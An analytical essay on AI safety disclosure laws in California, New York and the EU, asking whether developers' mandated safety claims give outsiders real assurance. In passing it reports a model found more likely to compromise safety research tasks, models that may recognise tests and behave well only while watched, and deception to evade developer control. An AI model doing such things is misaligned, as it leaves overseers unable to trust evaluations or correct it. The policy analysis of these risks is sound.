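# Do Mandated AI Safety Claims Give Real Assurance?

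## What the laws make developers say, and what would count as checking it

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to state how they manage the risk of a catastrophe. Developers publish some of these statements on their websites and send others in confidence to a regulator. The statements cover matters such as whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, whether it could escape its developer's control, and what the developer has done about these risks. A safety claim is a statement of this kind, in which the developer asserts that it did something, measured something, kept to its own rules, or holds a risk at an acceptable level. An attestation is a formal signed or published statement, by the developer or an outside party, that such a claim is true. The question is whether requiring these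 statements gives people outside the company good reason to believe them or mainly produces documents.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a typical claim when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, on September 1, 2026. The accompanying *System Card* (2026), a long technical document of the kind AI companies publish with new models, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the change to its greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

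It is hard to see how a reader could check that sentence, because the summary attaches no number to "low" or "very low". On June 25, Anthropic (2026) had already corrected a mix-up between the two phrases in the card for the preceding models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, where the executive summary had "low" and a later section had "very low". An attentive reader could have spotted the mismatch, but nobody outside the company could have worked out which phrase was correct.

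Assurance is justified confidence that a claim is true, based on evidence that would probably look different if the claim were false. Anthropic's sentence may well be correct, but it offers little assurance on its own, because a company that had misjudged the risk could have written the same words.

### What SB 53 requires

The American laws largely follow the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train general-purpose models with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

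A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

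Even the law's scope depends on how much computing went into training a model, which the developer knows and others have to estimate. The legislature evidently saw this difficulty. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and the legislature told it to aim for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify.

A large frontier developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The statute lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, the risks of using a model inside the company, and protection against theft of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The framework must describe how the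 developer "approaches" each topic, but the statute sets no minimum standard for any of them. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took to fulfil the framework. A system card that contains all the required information satisfies the duty.

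Developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services two kinds of report that are exempt from the state's public records law. Large developers must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. From 2027 the office will publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed.

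The ban on false statements does more than any other provision to make these documents something a court could examine. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about its management of that risk, and a large one may not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. It is uncertain how much this exception weakens the ban. In the comments under *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online summary of the act, one reader guessed that it would be "pretty hard" to prove in court that a statement did not qualify for the exception. Another worried that the ban gives companies a reason to say less about catastrophic risk in interviews and blog posts, where no law requires them to say anything.

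"Misleading" is broader than "false", and the act does not define it. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is a borderline case. Analysts at the Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared it with earlier cards and with those of OpenAI and Google. According to their *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the card included a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The analysts objected that Anthropic had reported this quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. It would be awkward to call the card misleading in the legal sense, because the finding was in it, but someone who read only the headline might have got the wrong impression.

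Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The act does not extend this retention duty to the logs and raw results behind a claim.

Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Developers can be fined for missing or deficient documents, unreported incidents, forbidden statements and failure to follow their own frameworks. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that makes a false statement breaks the law but does not face this fine.

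The act does not require audits, and it gives no state official a new right to inspect a model or repeat a test. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits by independent assessors. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy think tank, lists that requirement among the provisions the legislature left out of the new act. The remaining check is disclosure by employees. Those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents may take evidence of a violation, or of a specific and substantial danger to the public, to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the act forbids retaliation against them.

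### New York and the European Union

New York's law was stricter at first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, compares the two versions and shows that the amendments removed a requirement for an annual independent audit and a ban on releasing models that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Most of what replaced them copies California's wording.

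The remaining differences are mostly small, and some favour the regulator. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. A developer needs the regulator's agreement to file internal-use summaries less often than every three months. The regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, can write further rules, including rules on what developers must report or publish. But New York dropped its dedicated protection for whistleblowers, and only Illinois, of the three states, requires an outside audit.

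The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Providers of such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet these duties, and developers that sign it send their main safety documents to the AI Office. The office, which is part of the European Commission, can also demand information and evaluate models. Anthropic uses a single compliance framework for California's act and the European code.

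| Document | California | New York, from 2027 | European Union, under the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public | Public | AI Office; public summary only where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Report on a new model | Public | Public | AI Office; public summary on the same condition |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Department of Financial Services, in confidence | No separate filing |
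| Incident report | Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | AI Office, within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |

Rivals, journalists and researchers can check a public document for errors, but the developer writes it with those readers in mind and may redact parts of it. A confidential filing can include more information, but only the regulator's staff can find errors in it.

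### Four kinds of safety claim

The documents mix claims of very different sorts, often within one paragraph. It helps to separate them by what would prove them wrong.

A procedure claim reports what the developer did, such as which tests it ran, on which version of the model, and with which outside experts. Run logs, dated files and the testers' own records could refute it. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic says at the start of its findings that all the evaluations "in this section" used the final snapshot of the model. Two pages later it explains that several scores on biological risk came from an earlier snapshot without safeguards, because refusals would otherwise have lowered the scores. The two passages agree if "this section" means only the short summary that follows the phrase. Anthropic has the logs that would show which snapshot produced each score. Each outside tester has a small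 part of the evidence, because it knows what it received and when.

Measurement claims give a result, usually against a threshold. When OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family, it wrote that none of the three models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model was the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. That admission brought stronger safeguards, and a company would have little reason to invent it.

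A fair repeat of the test that gives a different result counts against a measurement claim. Small changes in method can change the result. When Anthropic recently updated its software for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory virology that include images, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic does not regard the shifts as meaningful, and they did not affect the comparison with human experts, who averaged 0.221. On a different virology task, however, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 against Anthropic's threshold of 0.80, where a similar shift could have changed which side of the threshold it fell on. Customers can repeat some public benchmarks on the released model, but only the developer, or someone it gives access to, can repeat a test that needs a version without safeguards.

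A compliance claim is a developer's statement that it followed its own framework. To refute it, someone has to compare the published framework with the internal record of what happened and find a conflict, such as a release approved before the assessment that should have informed it. The company and the employees who took part have that record, so whistleblower protection matters more for this kind of claim than for the others. How easily the claim can be refuted also depends on how precise the framework is. Anthropic sums up one commitment under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its older voluntary framework, as evaluating its models "regularly" against catastrophic risk thresholds. Hardly any schedule would breach that wording alone, whereas anyone with the two dates can check whether a developer kept a promise to publish a report by the day of release.

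A developer makes an adequacy claim when it says that the risk remaining after its tests and safeguards is acceptable. OpenAI described its safeguards for GPT-5.6 as tailored to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. A catastrophe would be strong evidence against such a claim, though a defender could still reply that unlikely events sometimes happen. Without a catastrophe, the evidence against it would be near misses, successful attacks on the safeguards, or a flaw in the developer's reasoning. The developer has much of this evidence, and attackers and outside researchers have some, but the evidence that would settle the matter may not exist yet.

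### Keeping to a framework and having a good one

Compliance assurance comes from checking whether a developer follows its own published framework, and adequacy assurance comes from checking whether the framework would reduce risk enough if followed. A company could promise one short biology quiz before each release, give it every time, and pass any compliance check without reducing the danger. A company might also miss a deadline in a very demanding framework without making its model more dangerous.

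SB 53 deals almost entirely with compliance. A developer must describe its approach and then follow it, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it does not. The act sets no limit on acceptable risk. The amendments to New York's law removed both the annual audit, which would have tested compliance, and the ban on releases that create unreasonable risk, which was a loose standard of adequacy.

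Engineers in older industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. A safety case breaks a broad conclusion into smaller claims and ties each to its evidence, so that a critic can find the weak step. No state law discussed here requires a safety case by name, but Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a company-wide assessment from August, comes close in form. Its treatment of misalignment rests on eight numbered claims, followed by a list of limitations.

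The third claim shows the value of this form, because it gives critics specific reasoning to dispute, which the bare word "low" does not. The claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic rates it "unlikely" given its experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given experiments with deliberately adversarial training, "somewhat unlikely" given how it trained the models in question, and "unlikely" given its direct assessment of them. Together, these moderate reasons can make a strong one, but only to the extent that they don't share a flaw. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might be such a flaw, since it could make both the earlier and current models look better than they are. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

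### How far a statement should move belief

The definition of assurance given earlier has an exact form. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an observer starts 80% confident in a claim, which is odds of 4 to 1. Every company whose claim is true publishes the required statement, and so do 95% of companies whose claim is false. (These numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured them.) The likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.95, or about 1.05, so seeing the statement raises the odds from 4 to about 4.2 and the observer's confidence from 80% to about 81%.

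If an auditor passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5, so the odds become 18 to 1 and confidence reaches about 95%. For example, among 100 companies, the claim is true of 80 and false of 20. Ninety-nine publish the statement, 80 of them truthfully, and 76 pass the audit, 72 truthfully.

The audit also produces bad news, which the statement hardly ever does. Twenty-four of the 100 companies fail, 16 of them with false claims, so a failure cuts an observer's confidence in a company's claim from 80% to about 33%. The other eight failed despite making true claims, and a regulator would have to decide what to do about them.

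The audit in this example raises confidence mainly because the auditor passes only 20% of false claims. An auditor that passed 85% of them would raise confidence only to about 81%, no better than the company's own statement. A penalty for false statements also works by reducing the share of false claims that get through. If fear of the Attorney General kept half of the companies with false claims from publishing them, a published statement would have a likelihood ratio of 2, and confidence would rise to about 89% without an audit. The disagreement over mandated claims is therefore largely about how often false claims get through under each arrangement.

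The calculation also applies only if "true" has a definite meaning. A company either ran a named test on a named date or it didn't, but a claim that a risk is "low" is true or false only once somebody has defined "low".

### Withheld access and missing methods

Outsiders cannot check many of these claims today, either because the developer keeps the evidence private or because no known method would produce it, even for the developer.

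The more familiar problem is that developers withhold the access outsiders need to check a claim. The CAISS analysts found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, because they depended on Anthropic's internal test software or proprietary methods, very large computing budgets, or configurations that the company does not offer to the public. The analysts found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either about comparisons between models and about whether test questions had leaked into training data. When Simula published these findings, Anthropic had shut down both models for all users to comply with a US export-control directive, so outsiders could not then repeat even the ordinary tests.

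Evaluators also get different degrees of access. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic announced it on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). METR (2026) used the programming interface that customers use, and Anthropic gave it some further information. METR's view that the model was a substantial step up on verifiable tasks was based partly on its own test and partly on what Anthropic shared in a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. For a broader judgement on how far AI now automates research at Anthropic, METR refers readers to a separate assessment for which it saw much more internal information.

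Missing methods are a harder problem, because a court order cannot provide them. One of Anthropic's biological tests measures whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past the screening systems of companies that sell synthetic DNA. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, well below the level that Anthropic treats as even a low concern. But Anthropic is increasingly worried that the results are a poor guide to whether the designs would work biologically, and it intends to retire the test. An inspector with every log could confirm the score but not what it implies about the danger. The problem is worse for hidden misalignment, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only while it is being tested.

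A rough way to tell the two problems apart is to imagine an honest expert who can read every file in the company, question every employee and run any version of the model. The expert could settle nearly all procedure claims, and also compliance claims wherever the framework is precise enough to be violated. For measurement claims, the expert could confirm the number but perhaps not what it means. Anthropic judged that the risk from Mythos 5.1 was low and no longer very low. The expert could examine the incidents that led to this change and look for mistakes in Anthropic's reasoning, but might still be unable to say which phrase was right.

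## The case that mandated statements work without verification

The state laws give nobody the access that imagined expert has. Their supporters still expect the required statements to improve how developers behave, and they had worked out most of the argument before SB 53 passed. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out the approach they recommended, which they called "trust but verify". The group endorsed no bill, but the legislature copied several of its principles almost word for word into the findings that open SB 53 (reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025).

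Under this design, the state trusts developers to choose their own safety practices, because they know the most about their models, but makes them disclose enough for others to check what they report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, applies the idea to the law as California is now implementing it. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that writes rules early may lock in ineffective ones, while one that waits may leave society exposed. It argues that SB 53 eases the dilemma by making companies produce evidence that later rules can use. Singer was a lead writer of both studies, so their agreement is unsurprising. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute also calls mandated transparency "the right starting point", because the technology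 changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

None of these writers calls disclosure a complete system. Bommasani and colleagues write that "transparency alone is insufficient" and also call for independent assessment. The case for doing without formal checks therefore applies mostly to the first few years, when inspectors would have no agreed tests to use. It also relies on informal checks by employees, rivals, researchers and prosecutors. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, went further and opposed proposals for mandatory audits in New York, arguing that they would add costs "without increasing safety".

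### How an unchecked statement can change conduct

SB 53 turns voluntary promises into legal duties. Several leading developers had already promised governments that they would test their models and publish safety frameworks, but a company that broke such a promise risked little more than embarrassment. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from July 2025, presents SB 53 as a way to codify those commitments and "establish a level playing field". A company that spends three weeks on safety tests falls three weeks behind a rival that skips them, and it has less reason to cut corners if the rival must keep its promises too. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* explains that the final act makes the commitments in a large developer's framework binding. The developer still decides what to promise, though, so a vague framework can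 leave little to enforce.

The ban on false statements exposes companies to a risk that grows as evidence comes out. Bommasani and colleagues cite examples from the tobacco and oil industries, while stressing that they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies. From 1954 tobacco manufacturers paid for public statements that emphasised doubt about the dangers of smoking, although their own research confirmed those dangers. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. In both cases the contradicting evidence remained in company files for years. Under a rule like California's, a knowingly false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the law when the company makes it, even if nobody can prove it until much later. An executive who approves such a statement has to consider that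 company files may later contradict it.

That threat depends on the files surviving, and SB 53's five-year retention duty does not cover the test logs.

A published framework also gives employees a standard for judging the company's conduct. If the framework promises a test before release and the company skips it, an engineer can report a specific breach, which is harder for a manager to dismiss than an opinion that the release is reckless. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed to a gap in older laws, many of which protect only people who report illegal conduct. A company could violate its own safety policy by releasing a model without breaking any law. SB 53 largely closes that gap for large developers by making the breach itself unlawful.

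Outsiders can compare companies more easily when all of them must address the same topics. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 developers on how much they disclosed. On average, developers scored 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about how they reduced them. When every company has to cover the same topics, a missing answer is easier to notice, and customers, insurers or journalists can ask why one company tests for something that another ignores. Without verification, though, the comparison may reward the company that writes best. Bommasani and colleagues hope that comparison will start a "race to the top", provided that safety measures are both disclosed and verified.

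Mandated statements also let the regulator gather evidence before it fixes standards. Building codes developed in roughly this way, through long trial and error that eventually let California set a maximum stair height of 7.5 inches. AI has had no such period. If a legislature had written its rules around the DNA-fragment test that Anthropic now intends to retire, every developer would be reporting a score of doubtful meaning. Incident reports and summaries of internal use can show officials which dangers are turning up in practice. *Radical Optionality* adds that reporting duties let governments practise collecting and analysing such information before they need it urgently.

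California may already be moving to the next stage. On November 18, 2026, less than eleven months after SB 53 took effect, Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory third-party oversight, emergency power to shut down AI systems and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). The plan fits the sequence that supporters of SB 53 had in mind, although the timing alone does not show that the law's filings informed it. It also suggests that the governor no longer considers statements enough.

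Gathering evidence first can do harm if the state is slow to act on it. Bommasani and colleagues recount how, in 1988, a self-copying program written by a student, Robert Tappan Morris, infected 5% to 10% of all internet-connected machines in a day. Researchers had warned of such security weaknesses long before, but officials dealt with incidents one at a time. By the time the internet became a commercial network, its insecure design was hard to change.

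### What a $1 million penalty deters

A penalty deters a company that weighs only money from making a false statement if the expected fine (the chance of a successful case multiplied by the amount) exceeds what the company gains by lying. Late in the process, lawmakers cut the maximum fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million per violation, according to the California State Assembly's list of the bill's final changes.

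The maximum fine is very small for the largest developers. OpenAI's revenue was about $10bn in the third quarter of 2026 (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). That is about $75,000 a minute over the 92-day quarter, so OpenAI would take in enough to cover the fine in about 13 minutes. The last line of the table assumes four quarters of revenue at the same level.

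| Penalty | Amount | Time OpenAI needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | 13 minutes |
| One violation under the earlier draft | $10 million | 2.2 hours |
| One hundred violations of SB 53 | $100 million | 22 hours |
| Maximum for providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, 3% of yearly turnover | $1.2 billion | 11 days |

Suppose a false statement lets a company of this size release a model a week early, raising that week's revenue by 1%, or $7.6 million. If the Attorney General has a 10% chance of proving the violation, the expected fine is $100,000. The expected fine would match the gain only if the company faced 76 separate violations, each at the maximum. These figures are illustrative, and the true chance of proof could be much lower than 10%. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an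 advocacy group, objects that the law has no systematic way to check compliance. Enforcement has to start from media reports, whistleblowers' tips or the Attorney General's own suspicions.

The simplest reply from the law's defenders is that one episode can produce several violations. A developer that skips a promised test, claims in its transparency report to have run it and then fails to report the resulting incident has broken three duties. The act does not settle whether the same false sentence in five documents counts as one violation or five, but even a generous count probably would not reach 76.

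A lawsuit can also cost a company far more than the fine, because it opens internal records. Each side can demand documents and testimony from the other, and in the tobacco cases this exposed what the companies had known. In 1998 the four largest manufacturers settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general. Bommasani and colleagues put the required payments over the first 25 years at between $200 billion and $240 billion, or $8 billion to $9.6 billion a year. But the settlement came more than four decades after the misleading campaign began and after an enormous number of deaths, and the states were suing over the cost of past harm. If an AI model has not yet hurt anyone, a false claim about it might not give anyone grounds for a suit of that size.

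Other laws carry larger penalties. The European Union can fine a developer for giving the Commission misleading information, up to the limit in the table. Companies that sell shares are liable to investors for material falsehoods. California itself considered a heavier penalty in SB 1047, which would have capped the fine for a first serious violation at 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or $50 million for a model that took $500 million of computing to train. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 does not tie fines to computing costs.

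On these numbers, SB 53's fine is too small by itself to deter a deliberate lie when a lot of money is at stake. It is more likely to prevent careless statements. Checking a doubtful sentence against the test records takes a company's staff a few hours, and the prospect of a public suit by the Attorney General is enough to justify that.

### What happened when executives had to certify accounts

The state AI laws are too new to have a record, so the nearest evidence comes from financial reporting. The law firm Akerman calls the approach of Illinois's law "loosely analogous to federal securities laws", because the state requires disclosure and leaves the public to judge. In 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company to certify each quarterly and annual report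 personally. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces a fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison, or up to $5 million and twenty years if the violation is wilful. SB 53 requires no personal signature, and its maximum fine for a whole company is $1 million, the same as the lower maximum for one executive under Sarbanes-Oxley.

Investors reacted unevenly to the first certifications. Shortly before the act passed, the Securities and Exchange Commission ordered the heads of more than 900 large companies to swear to their recent accounts, most of them by August 14, 2002. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) compared companies that certified on time with those that did not and found no significant effect on share prices or trading. Perhaps investors already knew whose accounts were doubtful. *Stock Market Reaction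 to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) examined only the 42 banking groups covered by the order and found that their shares rose unusually after certification, with a stronger effect for banks whose business was harder for outsiders to judge. That result is encouraging for AI, where outsiders can judge very little, but it comes from a small sample in one industry. Both studies also measure whether investors believed the signatures, not whether the accounts became more accurate.

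*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) came closer to measuring conduct. It examined two ways of inflating profits at American companies from 1987 to 2005. One is to adjust accounting estimates, such as how much customers will fail to pay. The other is to change the business itself, for instance by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Manipulation of estimates rose until 2002 and then fell, while manipulation through business decisions did the opposite. Companies apparently became more careful about what prosecutors could most easily call false, and some turned to manipulating profits through business decisions instead. An AI developer could do something similar by reporting every score accurately but choosing easier tests.

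It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the signatures. The same act created a new regulator for auditors and strengthened the committees that oversee them, and the scandals had already frightened executives. More importantly, outside auditors were already checking these accounts, so the studies show what certification might add to verification but give little evidence of how well it works alone.

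False accounts are also easier to expose than false safety claims. Accountants have detailed rules for what counts as revenue, and a bank can confirm how much money is in an account. Invented profits tend to come to light because the cash never arrives. Claims about what a developer did or measured resemble accounts in these respects, but a claim that a risk is "low" has no agreed definition, and evidence against it may not appear for a long time. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, ten years will pass without one about 90% of the time. If it is 0.1%, the figure is about 99%. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely under the smaller risk as under the larger one.

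### Whether liability teaches companies to say less

A company can avoid making a false statement by saying nothing, and evidence from securities law suggests that some do. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior*, studied companies involved in 827 class-action suits over their disclosures between 1996 and 2005. They found that the companies gave investors less information after the suits than before.

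Supporters' best answer is that SB 53 requires true statements as well as banning false ones. A large developer cannot stay silent about its risk assessments, because omitting the summary is a violation. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith may also help. In 1995, Congress protected honest financial forecasts from many lawsuits. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) found that more companies issued forecasts afterward and that they issued them more often. An AI developer that honestly reports an uncertain estimate has similar protection, which is a reason to keep the exception even though it makes prosecution harder.

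The answer works less well for detail the law does not require. Anthropic's August risk report set out eight claims in its argument on misalignment, along with the argument's limitations. A summary of a few paragraphs might have satisfied the statute and given the Attorney General less to examine. Interviews and blog posts are optional. The legislature could not easily close this gap by demanding fuller opinions. Bommasani and colleagues note that American courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure duty if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial", and less likely if it is highly subjective. Test results fit the first description far better than a company's judgement that its remaining risk is acceptable.

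### Whether employees can expose a false statement

Without an inspector, employees are the people most likely to know that a statement is false. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%. Journalists and industry regulators exposed many of the others. This is good evidence for the informal checking that supporters of SB 53 rely on, though a study of exposed frauds cannot count those that stayed hidden. The study also shows why employees who report fraud need protection, since 82% of those whose names became public said that they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

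Critics consider SB 53's whistleblower protection too narrow. Its special rules cover only staff who work on critical safety risks, and the legislature removed contractors shortly before passing the bill. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late amendments weakened safeguards critics had sought. Luskin (2025) objected in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that the definition of catastrophic risk requires more than an employee's honest belief that something is wrong. An employee who sees a dangerous shortcut may not know whether it could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

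For false statements, though, the objection has a good reply. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, points out that a company that fails in its duties under the act has broken California law, and that any employee who reports this is protected as a whistleblower. The protection comes from section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. According to Smith (2026), a lawyer who writes guides to the code, the section covers almost every employer and reports about almost any law, as long as the employee reasonably believes the conduct is illegal. The legislature expanded it in 2003 with Enron and WorldCom in mind, according to the California Supreme Court's opinion in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc*. A marketing employee who reasonably believes that a system card misstates a test result can therefore go to the Attorney General without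 being on the safety team or estimating how many deaths could result.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for the employees covered by the special rules. The code, as published on FindLaw, requires monthly updates to the person who made the report. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, adds that officers and directors must receive quarterly summaries. These summaries could weaken the good-faith defence, because if a director read in March that a test had failed, the company will struggle to argue that it honestly reported a pass in April.

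If an employee reports a danger that breaks no rule, for example because the company's framework does not mention it, only the special protection applies, and only to staff who work on these risks. Contractors are worse off than staff because both the general law and the special protection are for employees. Developers often hire outside specialists to attack a model before its release, and these specialists may know better than most of the company's own staff whether its account of the tests is true.

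## The case that mandated statements turn into paperwork

Employees can expose a false statement, but they can do little about one that is too vague to be false. Sceptics expect many mandated claims to be that vague. Their main worry is symbolic compliance, in which a company produces the visible signs of compliance without changing the conduct the law is meant to change. Such a company publishes a framework on time and assigns someone to update it, but trains and releases its models much as it would have without the law.

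### Why rules and work drift apart

The idea comes from sociology. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why so many organisations have elaborate policies and departments that bear little relation to their daily work. The usual explanation was that formal structures help people coordinate. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations also adopt them because courts, governments and the public expect them, and because having them brings legitimacy and money whether or not they help. The expected procedures often fit the work badly, so following them to the letter would get in the way, and close inspection would document the mismatch. Organisations therefore tend to keep the formal structure but do the work differently, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

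A decoupled organisation states its goals ambiguously and avoids collecting data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's example, hospitals "treat, not cure, patients". Inspection becomes a ceremony, and outsiders such as accrediting agencies go along with it because accepting a credential is easier than checking whether it is warranted. None of this requires anyone to lie, and Meyer and Rowan thought that the people involved mostly acted in good faith and that their confidence in one another kept the work going.

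They expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find it hard to judge the output. A customer can tell whether a bolt fits, so a bolt factory has to organise itself around making good bolts. An AI developer's customers notice quickly when its model writes bad code, but nobody can easily observe how much its safety work has reduced the chance of a catastrophe. The theory would therefore predict more decoupling in safety than in the rest of the business. This is only a prediction, since the 1977 article offered propositions for others to test.

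Michael Power, an accounting scholar, applied the same suspicion to auditors in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Audits had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much else. An auditor who cannot judge teaching or medicine directly will usually check whether the organisation has a system for controlling quality and whether its records show that the system is being used. The organisation then learns to produce records that auditors can check, and everyone may be reassured even though nobody has observed the teaching or treatment itself.

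American civil rights law banned discrimination at work but did not specify what employers had to do to comply. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman described how employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which were visible signs of effort. Edelman and colleagues then examined 1,024 federal discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999 in *When Organizations Rule* (2011). They found that judges had become more likely over time to infer from the mere existence of these structures that an employer was treating people fairly. Judges deferred most when plaintiffs had little power and when the case depended on something the court could not observe directly.

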